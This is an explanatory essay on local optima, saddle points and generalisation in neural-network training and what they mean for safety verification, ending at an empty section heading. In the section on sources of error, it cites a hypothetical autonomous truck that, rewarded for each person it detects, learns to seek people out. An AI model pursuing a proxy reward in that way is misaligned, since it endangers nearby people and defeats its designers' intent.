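# Local optima and imperfect generalisation in neural-network training as sources of errors in deployed AI systems

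## How training sets a network's parameters, and what a safety requirement asks of them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training starts from arbitrary parameter values and changes them little by little until the function's outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. Such networks help steer cars and read medical scans, where a wrong output can injure someone. Before conventional software is used in such a role, its makers have to show that it meets a stated safety requirement, and they can point to a specification and the lines of code that implement it. For a network, they have only a list of parameter values to point to. One line of argument concludes that nobody can verify such a list against a safety requirement, because training may have stopped at a poor result or fitted the wrong pattern, and nobody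 can tell by looking at the numbers. How far this argument holds depends first on how training works.

### One neuron and one training step

The smallest network is a single neuron. It multiplies its input x by a weight w, adds a bias b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: f(x) = max(0, wx + b). Such a neuron is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron with several inputs has a weight for each. A layer consists of many neurons side by side, and a deep network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) studies two-layer networks that add up the outputs of k ReLU neurons, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, so the graph of the function consists of flat pieces joined along creases. The weights and biases are a network's parameters, and they determine its output for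 every input. *Deep learning optimization tasks and metaheuristic methods* (Biedrzycki, Zawistowski and Twardowski, 2019) lists image and language models from 2013 to 2018 with between 1.7 million and about 900 million parameters.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on given data. A common choice is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over the examples. Suppose the only example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 3, and the neuron starts with w = 0.5 and b = 0. Its output is 1 and its loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient lists the slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Here the slope is −8 for w and −4 for b, so raising either one lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter.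 With a learning rate of 0.05, w becomes 0.9 and b becomes 0.2, the output rises to 2, and the loss falls from 4 to 1. A second step lowers the loss to 0.25. The same rule applies to a network with millions of parameters: new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient.

If the same neuron starts at w = −0.5, the weighted input is −1, the output is 0 and the loss is 9. Small changes to w or b leave the output at 0, so both slopes are zero and the update changes nothing. The loss stays at 9, although w = 1.5 and b = 0 would reduce it to zero. The neuron is at a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. This case shows that the outcome of the search can depend on where it starts, but one neuron with one example is a poor guide to large networks, where thousands of other neurons can compensate for one that is stuck at 0.

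A random number generator sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. The order matters because most developers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, as using all the data would take too much computation. Biedrzycki and colleagues describe this as the most popular way to train deep networks. A single number, the random seed, fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same data and code but different seeds will normally end at different parameter values.

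Developers also divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to compute gradients and the validation set to make choices that gradient descent does not make, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the finished network will perform on new inputs from the same source. This estimate is unbiased only if nothing in the test set influenced the earlier choices. Usage of these terms is loose, even in guidance for safety engineers. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), calls the validation set "verification data". It also allows developers to adjust parameters using test results, which in effect makes the test set a second validation set. Neither "validation set" nor "verification data" refers to verification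 and validation in the safety-engineering sense, which we discuss below.

### Why the search carries no guarantee

*Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) calls gradient-based training methods heuristics, meaning that they usually work but do not guarantee the best solution. The immediate reason is that the loss is not a convex function of the network's parameters. It can have many hollows of different depths, unlike a convex, bowl-shaped loss, where every downhill path leads to the lowest level. A method that uses only the local slope cannot determine whether a deeper hollow lies elsewhere.

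*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) gives a reason to doubt that any fast training procedure works in every case. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as these. Blum and Rivest considered a network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and three neurons, two of which feed the third. The neurons are an older type than the ReLU and output only +1 or −1, depending on whether the weighted sum passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds make this network reproduce a given set of labelled examples is NP-complete.

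Their proof turns set splitting, a known NP-complete problem, into a training set. Set splitting asks whether a collection of objects can be divided into two parts so that no group on a given list lies wholly in one part. Each object becomes a negative example with a single 1 among its inputs. Each group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member, and the all-zero input is also positive. With three objects and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive ones are 000, 110 and 011. Each of the network's two hidden neurons acts as a plane that can cut points off from the origin. If the two planes together cut off every negative point and no positive one, the objects whose points the first plane cuts off form one part, and the remaining objects form the other. No group can lie wholly in one part, because a plane that cuts off 100 and 010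 from the origin must also cut off their sum, 110, which is positive. Conversely, every valid split yields two suitable planes. (Six extra examples rule out other ways in which the third neuron might combine the two.) A fast method for training this small network could therefore be used to solve set splitting, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

Later proofs cover the ReLU. According to Froese and Hertrich, others had already shown that fitting even a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard when the number of inputs may grow. They show that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard with only two inputs, even when the question is just whether the loss can reach exactly zero. Approximating the minimum loss to within a multiplicative factor is therefore NP-hard too, because a method guaranteed to come within, say, ten times the minimum would have to return zero whenever the minimum is zero. *The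 Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that even for the simplest ReLU network, it is NP-hard to approximate the lowest squared error to within an almost polynomial factor.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns against reading the three-neuron theorem as a proof that small networks are impossible to train. The theorem also assumes a fixed network, and Blum and Rivest point out that a different network might make the same examples easy to learn. They show that a single neuron can classify the same data as one variant of their three-neuron network if it receives all products of pairs of inputs as well as the original inputs, and linear programming trains this neuron quickly. A larger network also helps. Froese and Hertrich note that when a two-layer ReLU network has at least as many neurons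 as there are data points, some setting of its parameters fits the data exactly, provided that no input appears with two different labels. Developers today tend to use large networks, so the hardness results don't settle whether their training searches fail. The results are evidence only against procedures that are both fast and certain to succeed on every case. Slow exact procedures exist, but the best one that Froese and Hertrich cite for two-layer ReLU networks takes time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so it is too slow for networks of practical size.

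The search also gives no proof of how good its result is. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, analyse training with parameters of finite length, as real computers store them, and find that for ReLU networks the question "is there a setting with loss at most γ?" is NP-complete. Finding such a setting proves that the answer is "yes", because anyone can compute its loss quickly. But if every "no" answer also had a short, checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, contrary to a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. If the loss cannot go below zero and the search reaches zero, the result is known to be a global optimum, a setting with the lowest loss that the network can reach on those data. Where training ends at a loss above zero, the developer does not know whether the network could have reached a lower one.

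### Four sources of error

Even a certificate would answer a narrower question than the one a user has, because the lowest loss on the training data is not the aim. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate the errors that come from the search from those that do not. They measure a trained model against the best conceivable prediction rule, the one with the lowest expected loss over the source from which the data come. (Even this rule errs where the input does not settle the answer.) The excess over it has three parts:

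E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

The approximation error, E_app, is the gap in error between the best rule and the best function that the chosen type of network can express. The estimation error, E_est, arises because developers minimise the loss on a finite sample, and the function that fits the sample best is usually not the one that does best on new data. The rest is the optimisation error, E_opt, which arises because the search does not find the best fit to the sample. As a hypothetical example, if the best rule errs on 2% of new inputs, the best network of the chosen type on 3%, the network with the lowest training loss on 6%, and the network that the search returns on 6.5%, then E_app is 1 percentage point, E_est is 3 and E_opt is 0.5.

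A local optimum belongs under E_opt, and removing it would gain half a point in these invented figures. Actual shares vary, and the formula does not predict them, but it shows that a bad stopping point is one candidate among several when a network errs. E_opt can also be negative. The function with the lowest training loss is not the one with the lowest expected loss, so a search that stops short of it may, by luck or design, do better on new inputs. Bottou and Bousquet argue that there is little point in minimising the training loss very accurately, since it only approximates the expected loss. They find that when computing time is the limit, stochastic gradient descent (which updates the parameters on one random example at a time) gives better results on new data than more precise methods, because it gets through more examples. However, their calculation assumes a convex loss with a single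 minimum. The decomposition still applies to neural networks, but the calculated speeds do not, and the analysis cannot be used to estimate how much harm local optima do.

Approximation, estimation and optimisation error are all measured using the loss, but the loss can itself be a source of error because, as Biedrzycki and colleagues remark, it is a proxy for the task. The IET guide gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous truck whose designers want it to detect people nearby and therefore reward it for each detection. Training may then produce a truck that goes looking for people. The truck would be dangerous even if all three errors were zero. A better search during training would not make it safer, and might make it more dangerous by producing a truck that collects more of the reward.

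### What a safety requirement asks

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A safety requirement states what a system must or must not do so that a hazard stays acceptably unlikely. The IET guide explains that in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a safety requirement consists of a safety function and an integrity level. The safety function is what the system does to reach or keep a safe state, such as cutting the power when a guard opens. The integrity level expresses how much confidence the function must deserve. For functions that act on demand, the guide gives permitted failure probabilities from one in ten down to one in 100,000, depending on the level. For functions assessed by dangerous failures per hour, the range is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹.

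A loss, by contrast, is usually an average over examples, so it can be very low even when the few remaining errors all fall on the inputs that matter most for safety. A low loss is also not evidence about a hazard unless somebody has shown how the two are related.

Verification and validation supply such a connection. IEC 61508, as reproduced in the IET guide, defines verification as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a product meets its requirements. Validation is the same kind of confirmation that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use are fulfilled". Engineers often shorten these to "did we build it right?" and "did we build the right thing?" A product can pass verification and fail validation because a requirement is only a proxy for what people want. The guide gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic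 light, which does not allow for a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through.

Engineers verify conventional software largely by tracing the requirement through to the code. They break it down into smaller requirements, write code for each, and check at every stage that nothing has been lost or added. They also test the software, but the guide reports that standards do not accept testing alone as sufficient for any real computer system. A trained network's behaviour comes from the data rather than from stepwise refinement of the requirement, so an engineer cannot point to any part of the network as the implementation of a particular safety function. The guide concludes that testing alone is unlikely to satisfy existing standards for learned components either, and adds that the profession has not yet agreed on what should supplement it.

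In the early 2000s, Kurd and Kelly examined what a safety case for a neural network would need in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They observed that networks in safety-critical fields had until then served only as advisers, because nobody had made a convincing argument for giving them a larger role. They listed several obstacles, including the need to represent the desired function with a limited number of training and test samples, noise in the data, the loss of earlier learning as training continues, and poor generalisation. They also listed the possibility that training settles in a local minimum instead of the global one, and the difficulty of knowing when to stop training.

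Local minima get a single sentence in that list. Kurd and Kelly think one of the key problems is that engineers cannot get a white-box view of a network, meaning an account of its behaviour in terms of its inner parts. A typical network's function is spread over its weights in a way that nobody can follow. Engineers therefore have to rely on test sets, which give one overall error figure, and they can neither search the design for hazards nor give assurance that it meets a requirement. Kurd and Kelly add that much of the work others had presented as a contribution to safety improved generalisation without supplying any safety argument. Their short conceptual paper has no experiments and does not claim that the problem is insoluble. It proposes criteria that an acceptable network would have to meet, including that its outputs are never hazardous, and suggests looking for designs in which each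 parameter has a meaning that an engineer can state.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order and made somewhat stronger than Kurd and Kelly made them, these worries form an argument:

1. Training may stop at a parameter setting worse than the best available.
2. A setting that fits the training data may be wrong on new inputs.
3. Neither failure can be read off the parameter values.
4. Proof and testing cannot settle the matter to the level that a safety requirement demands.

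Therefore the parameter values cannot be verified against the requirement.

The conclusion depends much less on local optima than the order of the premises suggests. Even if training always found the global optimum, the resulting network could still be wrong on new inputs, and verification would still fail if inspection, proof and testing could not rule that out. Premise 1 matters instead as an explanation of errors. How much better optimisation would improve safety depends on how many failures in use occur because training stopped at a poor local optimum.

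Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny because they are only claims about what may happen. The stuck neuron above is enough to show that training can stop at a bad setting. But any engineered part may fail, and engineers still use bolts because they know roughly how often bolts break and under what load. So how often each failure occurs in networks of the size now in use matters more than whether it can occur.

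Premise 3 would be false if someone could work out from the weights what a network will do, even for a limited class of behaviours. Whether premise 4 holds depends on the failure rate the requirement allows, since a test campaign far too small to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands may be ample for one in ten. The conclusion, if it holds, applies to the parameter values and not necessarily to the system around them. The IET guide recommends surrounding a learned component with a simple rule-based layer that keeps its outputs within safe limits. Where such limits exist, engineers can verify the layer by conventional means and leave the network inside it unverified.

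## Local optima, saddle points and plateaus

Training slows down where the gradient is close to zero and stops where it is exactly zero. In either case, a developer sees much the same flat loss curve. Some of these places are local optima, but at others the loss can still fall, and may do so if training runs for longer. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, that training may stop at a setting worse than the best available.

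### Gradient and Hessian

A stationary point is a parameter setting at which the gradient is zero. Local and global optima are also called local and global minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, call a local minimum strict if every other setting in some neighbourhood of it has a larger loss, and flat otherwise. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious. A saddle point is a stationary point from which some direction leads to lower loss. This definition would also cover peaks, but *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the loss of a neural network has no peaks apart from trivial ones. This is because the usual losses are bowl-shaped in the weights of the last layer. A plateau is a region in which the loss hardly changes.

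The gradient is zero at both minima and saddle points, but the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, can often be used to tell them apart. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter (or the same one) increases. The eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. At a stationary point, the loss rises on both sides along a direction with a positive eigenvalue and falls on both sides along one with a negative eigenvalue. The point is a strict local minimum if all eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle point if some are positive and others negative. If some are zero and the rest positive, the Hessian is not enough to classify the point. For example, w⁴ and w³ both have zero slope and zero curvature at w = 0, but only w⁴ has a minimum there.

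### One weight and two minima

A network with a single weight w and no bias outputs ReLU(wx). It has two training examples, the input 1 with correct output 1 and the input −1 with correct output 2. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. If w is positive, the output is w at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so the loss is (w − 1)² + 4. If w is negative, the output is 0 at x = 1 and −w at x = −1, so the loss is 1 + (w + 2)². The loss has local minima at w = 1, where it is 4, and at w = −2, where it is 1. At both points the slope is 0 and the Hessian, here a single number, is 2.

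If the steps are small, the sign of the starting weight determines where training ends. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at w = 0.5 moves to 0.6, then to 0.68, and on towards 1. A run that starts at −0.5 moves to −0.8, then to −1.04, and on towards −2. If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs end at the worse minimum. Larger steps can move a run from one hollow to the other. With a learning rate of 0.8, a run that starts at w = 3 moves to −0.2 after one step and then settles at −2.

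The training curve has the same shape at both minima. The loss falls quickly and then levels off, at 4 for the spurious minimum and at 1 for the global minimum. A final loss above zero does not show that training has reached the spurious minimum, because the loss is 1 even at the global minimum. Repeating the training with other random seeds may reveal the lower loss.

A plateau appears if the examples are instead (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the first number is the input and the second is the right answer. For positive w the loss is 5(w − 1)², and w = 1 fits both examples exactly. For negative w the neuron outputs 0 for both examples, so the loss is always 5 and the training curve is a horizontal line from the first step. Although no nearby w has a higher loss, every negative w is a spurious, flat local minimum by the definition above.

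The simplest saddle point needs two weights. If a network multiplies its input first by u and then by v, with no ReLU, and is trained on the single example (1, 1), its loss is (uv − 1)². At u = v = 0 both slopes are zero. The second derivatives with respect to u alone and v alone are also zero, but the mixed one is −2, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. The loss rises from 1 if u and v move in opposite directions and falls if they move together, reaching zero at u = v = 1. Training that starts exactly at the saddle point stays there, but training from almost any nearby point moves away from it. With a start at u = v = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss is still 0.99 after ten steps, 0.75 after twenty and below 0.01 after thirty.

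A saddle point usually shows up as a flat stretch in the loss followed by a drop, and before the drop it looks like a minimum. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measures the Hessian during such a stretch. In one setting, the loss dropped only at around step 8,700. Before that, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so there was a way down, but its curvature was about 560 times weaker than the strongest. Successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions until the optimiser reached the way down. After training converged, the smallest eigenvalue was positive, so the end point was a local minimum.

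Some networks pass several saddle points in a row. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), when the starting weights are small, the loss curve alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, and the function the network computes becomes more complex with each drop. Theorists have proved this for some simple cases, but not for the whole course of training in deeper networks.

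Leaving a flat stretch does not always improve a network. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a very small network learned from 100 examples over two million steps. It left an early plateau, slowed down near the best available function, and then moved to parameters that fitted the training examples better but new inputs worse. When the examples contained noise, the training error stayed flat near the best function, so a developer who mistook this stretch for a trap and kept training would have made the network worse.

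### Optimality and safety

The one-weight network with two minima also shows that the setting with the lowest loss can fail a safety requirement that another setting meets. Suppose the output at x = 1 must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The network meets this requirement at the local minimum, w = 1, where the output is 1, but not at the global minimum, w = −2, where the output is 0. A developer who noticed the local minimum and restarted training until the loss was lower would have replaced an acceptable network with an unacceptable one. If the requirement is instead that the output at x = −1 exceed 1.5, the network meets it at the global minimum, where the output is 2, and fails it at the local minimum, where the output is 0.

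Which minimum is global depends on the mix of training examples. If the example at x = 1 appeared five times in the training set, the loss would be 4 at w = 1 and 5 at w = −2, making w = 1 the global minimum instead of w = −2. But how often an input appears in the training data does not show how much harm an error on it would do.

No value of w meets both requirements, because one needs w to be between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other needs it to be below −1.5. Better optimisation cannot help, because the network is too small. With a second neuron, the output becomes ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), and setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2 fits both examples exactly and meets both requirements.

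The second neuron also makes training more likely to succeed. With small steps, training reaches zero loss whenever the two starting weights have opposite signs, which happens in half of all random starts. With ten neurons, it fails only if all ten starting weights have the same sign, which happens in one of every 512 random starts.

### Spurious minima in networks of up to 20 neurons

To measure how often a search ends at a spurious minimum, researchers need a task whose global minimum they know. They can create one by training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student with at least as many neurons as the teacher can copy it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero and every local minimum above zero is spurious. The experiments below also use the expected loss over all inputs instead of the loss on a finite sample. This setup removes approximation error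 and estimation error, so any loss left after training is optimisation error.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied student and teacher networks that add up the outputs of their ReLU neurons. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution and used a teacher whose weight vectors were perpendicular to each other and had length 1. They proved that this problem has spurious minima for every teacher width from 6 to 20 neurons, even when the student is as wide as the teacher. Several theorists had previously hoped to prove that the problem has no spurious minima.

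Their proof starts from actual training runs. Gradient descent almost never lands exactly on a stationary point, so a tiny gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby. Safran and Shamir took the end point of a run and used a computer, with guaranteed numerical accuracy, to establish three bounds: the gradient has a length of at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B. It follows that at a distance t from the end point, in any direction, the loss has risen by at least

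−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this quantity is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the lowest point in the ball lies strictly inside the sphere and is a local minimum. A further bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss at this minimum is not zero.

Safran and Shamir then counted how often gradient descent ended at such minima, with 1,000 random starts for each width. When student and teacher were equally wide, it did so in 0.3% of runs at width 6, 34.6% at width 10, 80.3% at width 15 and 94% at width 20. One extra student neuron reduced these shares sharply, although a 20-neuron student with a 19-neuron teacher still ended at one in 49.1% of runs. With two or more extra neurons, they found no spurious minima in students of up to 20 neurons.

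These minima are common, but the failures are small when measured by average loss. At width 20, the trapped runs had an average loss of 0.033. A student that always gave the average answer would have a loss of about 3.4, so the trapped students still accounted for roughly 99% of the variation in the teacher's answers.

The error on individual inputs can be much larger. All three trapped runs at width 6 ended with the same weights, apart from the order of the neurons. Five student neurons each nearly matched a different teacher neuron. The remaining teacher neuron responds only to the first input, with a weight of 1, but its counterpart in the student had a weight of −0.60 on that input. The loss was only 0.025, yet if the first input is 1 and the other five are 0, the published weights give 1.54 when the correct output is 1. If the first input is −1 instead, they give 0.60 rather than 0.

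Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explain where these minima come from. In this set-up, the loss depends only on the overlaps between weight vectors, which measure how closely each student neuron aligns with each teacher neuron and each other student neuron. Huang and colleagues therefore derived equations for how the overlaps change during training with very small steps, and solved them from 10,000 random starts. The final losses clustered at a few separate levels.

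Each level corresponds to a particular number of student neurons that point away from the teacher neurons they should match. Each misaligned neuron causes a large error, which the correctly aligned neurons offset by adjusting their weights. The gradient is then zero, and no small turn of the misaligned neuron lowers the loss. Removing the error would require turning that neuron around and undoing the adjustments in all the others, which no sequence of small downhill steps achieves.

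For a teacher with 17 neurons, Huang and colleagues report the following shares of starts:

| Wrong-way neurons at the end | Student with 17 neurons | Student with 18 neurons | Student with 19 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| One | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Three | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

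The columns add up to less than 100%, presumably because some runs end with more than four wrong-way neurons or do not settle. The gain from the second extra neuron is also less certain than it appears in the table. For plain gradient descent with 19 neurons, a comparison of training methods in the same paper gives 77.5% instead of 99.63%, and 99.48% when the student also trains its output weights.

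An extra neuron helps by giving the search a new direction to move in. If the loss falls in that direction, a setting that was a minimum for 17 neurons becomes a saddle point with 18. Huang and colleagues tested this by slightly moving trapped student networks from the points where training had ended. Students as wide as the teacher returned to those points, but wider ones escaped. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) similarly proves that adding one or two neurons, depending on the family, turns several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima into saddle points.

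But extra width does not remove every trap. The wider student still has minima with two or more wrong-way neurons, which Huang and colleagues describe as new structures involving the added neuron rather than leftovers from the narrower student. Extra width also helps only if training can shrink the surplus neurons to zero. When the researchers prevented this by fixing the length of every weight vector, a student with two surplus neurons never got below a loss of about 0.355.

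Zimmermann and colleagues construct a teacher with only three neurons and two inputs for which spurious minima exist at every student width from three upwards. Adding a linear skip connection, a direct path from input to output that bypasses the neurons, removes these minima. Their theorem covers teachers whose output weights are positive and whose weight vectors lie in one plane, and it rules out only spurious minima at which no student output weight is negative. The construction shows that increasing width does not always eliminate spurious minima, but it does not show that training often reaches them.

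The wrong-way mechanism depends on the type of neuron. Huang and colleagues found it with the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, a variant that passes on a small fraction of each negative input. In a few runs with a smooth S-shaped function, training still ended at local minima, but no neuron pointed the wrong way. All of these student networks are tiny and have a single layer of neurons, so their trapping rates can't be used to estimate those of the wide and deep networks now in use.

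### Channels to infinity

A training run that appears to have reached a local minimum may not be at a stationary point. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes channels in which the loss keeps falling, but so slowly that training seems to have stopped.

The channels run alongside lines of stationary points that arise from copying a neuron. Duplicating a neuron in a network at a stationary point, and splitting its output weight a between the copies as γa and (1 − γ)a, leaves the network's function unchanged for any number γ. Each value of γ gives another stationary point, so the single point becomes a line. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* distinguishes sets of this kind that consist only of minima, only of saddle points, or of both. Martinelli and colleagues found that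 very small networks without biases ended on such a line in 10% to 30% of runs. This almost never happened when they added biases, and they conclude that the lines themselves are harmless in realistic settings.

In a channel, two neurons become nearly identical as their input weights approach each other, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Suppose two neurons in a network with one input x have input weights w + 0.005 and w − 0.005 and output weights 100 and −100. Together they contribute 100 times the difference between their activations, which is approximately the derivative of a neuron's activation with respect to its input weight. No single neuron of this type can compute that function. If the gap between the input weights halves and the output weights double, the approximation error falls to about a quarter and the loss falls a little further. The loss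 is lowest in the limit where the gap is zero and the output weights are infinite, so the minimum lies at infinity.

In general, the pair also has a part that acts as an ordinary neuron. If σ is the function that each neuron applies to its weighted input, the pair's contribution approaches

c·σ(w·x) + (v·x)·σ′(w·x),

where c is the sum of the two output weights, σ′ is the derivative of σ, and v is a vector that training determines. The second term is a gated linear unit: a linear function of the input, v·x, multiplied by a gate. For the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the gate varies between 0 and 1. Some designers build such units into networks on purpose, whereas here they emerge from training.

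Each time the gap halves, the slope along the channel falls to about an eighth, so the loss curve looks flat. The channel walls also get steeper, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian roughly quadruples. Gradient descent becomes unstable when that eigenvalue exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the distance it started from. Ordinary training methods therefore enter a channel and soon get stuck. The result looks like a flat minimum with finite weights, and it could easily be mistaken for a good one because some researchers regard flat minima as a sign of good performance on new data.

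Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks with up to three hidden layers on five kinds of regression task, using numerical solvers that follow the downhill path far more precisely than ordinary training does. They counted a run as being in a channel if its weights had grown very large, two neurons had almost the same input weights, and over 90% of the movement in parameter space was along the channel. They report that runs had a substantial probability of ending in a channel on every task, and that this probability was higher when the target function was rougher. The solvers never converged to a point in a channel. When the researchers repeatedly halved the gap between the two neurons' input weights by hand and let training continue, the loss kept falling. This supports the claim that the minimum lies at infinity, although they have no general proof.

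Runs that ended in channels had similar losses to runs that ended at ordinary minima, and in one small example the best solution lay at the end of a channel. But training that stalls at the entrance stops short of the lowest loss in that channel, so it fits premise 1. The difference in loss may be small, since the pair of neurons already approximates the gated linear unit there. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, but they have not yet measured how often training ends in one.

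## Whether large networks get stuck in training

The students that ended at spurious minima in the experiments above had at most 20 neurons, and adding one or two neurons let most of them escape. If that trend continues, a network with thousands of neurons per layer should hardly ever end at a bad local optimum. Theory and experiments partly support this, but the theorems assume conditions that networks in use rarely meet, and large training runs can fail for other reasons.

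### How width changes the odds

Adding neurons to the one-weight network with two minima makes training more reliable. If the starting weights and the steps are small, training fails only when all the starting weights have the same sign. For k neurons with random signs, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2^(1−k), which falls from 50% for k = 2 to about 0.2% for k = 10 and one in 500,000 for k = 20. When the signs are mixed, the positive weights, which fit the input 1, end up summing to 1, and the negative weights, which fit the input −1, end up summing to −2.

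Any setting in which all k weights are positive and add up to 1 is still a spurious local minimum with a loss of 4, however large k is. Extra width only makes training less likely to start at a point that leads to one of these minima. A proof that a wide network has spurious minima is therefore weak evidence about how often training reaches them.

*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) proves a similar effect for a constructed task with d inputs. A single ReLU neuron has an exponentially small probability in d of starting in the basin of a good minimum. For a two-layer network, the probability of starting in a poor basin falls exponentially with the number of neurons, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of d. A task made of 1,000 separate copies of the example above shows why. With one neuron per copy, all 1,000 neurons must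 start with the right sign, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With 20 neurons per copy, the probability that any copy fails is at most 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.2%. If the number of copies doubles, adding just one neuron to each copy keeps the risk the same.

### Theorems for linear and very wide networks

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no ReLU in between. These networks can express only linear functions, but their loss is not convex, because the weights multiply each other. Kawaguchi proved that, for any depth and layer widths, every local minimum of the squared loss is global and every other stationary point is a saddle point. The theorem assumes that the network has no more outputs than inputs and that the data meet some mild conditions, such as having no redundant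 input dimensions. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result about minima to other differentiable convex losses and shows that it can fail for losses with kinks.

Kawaguchi also found that networks with two or more hidden layers have saddle points at which the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Training can be so slow near such a point that even a network without bad minima looks stuck for a long time. The two-weight network with the loss (uv − 1)² had a curvature of −2 in one direction at its saddle point at zero. With three weights and the loss (uvw − 1)², every second derivative at zero is zero, and the loss falls only as the product of all three weights grows. If all three start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss takes almost 500 steps to fall to 0.75, compared with about twenty for the two-weight network. The three-weight loss then drops below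 0.01 within about ten more steps.

For ReLU networks, Kawaguchi obtained the same conclusions only by assuming that each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. He calls this assumption unrealistic. In the k-neuron example, training gets trapped because the signs of the input and the weight determine whether a neuron is on.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, took a different approach and followed the errors during training instead of classifying the stationary points. If e lists the network's errors on the n training examples and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the errors to approximately

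(I − ηG)e,

where I is the identity matrix. The entry of the matrix G for examples i and j measures how much a correction to the output for example j also changes the output for example i. If the smallest eigenvalue of G is λ and the learning rate is small, each step shrinks the errors by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01, for example, a thousand steps reduce them to less than a ten-thousandth of their original size. This would not normally last, because G changes as the weights change. But in a very wide network each weight needs to move only a tiny distance, so G stays almost constant and the errors shrink to zero.

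"Very wide" here means far wider than any real network. For residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, Du and colleagues' theorem requires a width (neurons per layer) that grows as n⁴H², where n is the number of training examples and H is the number of layers. For ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million images, n⁴ alone is about 10²⁴. The theorem also assumes a squared loss, a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, and gradients computed from all the data at every step.

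Later proofs need much less width. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) weakens earlier conditions, some of which required width to grow as fast as n²⁴, where n is the number of training examples. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) requires only that the number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of training examples, and proves that this rate is close to the best possible. Some image networks satisfy such a condition, but language models often do not. For example, one language model discussed below has 410 million parameters and is trained to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

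A guarantee of zero training loss does not mean that the network has learned anything useful. Du and colleagues note that gradient descent can reach zero loss even when the labels are arbitrary, and Kawaguchi and Huang found that their networks did well on new inputs when trained on a natural data set but not when trained on a random one.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

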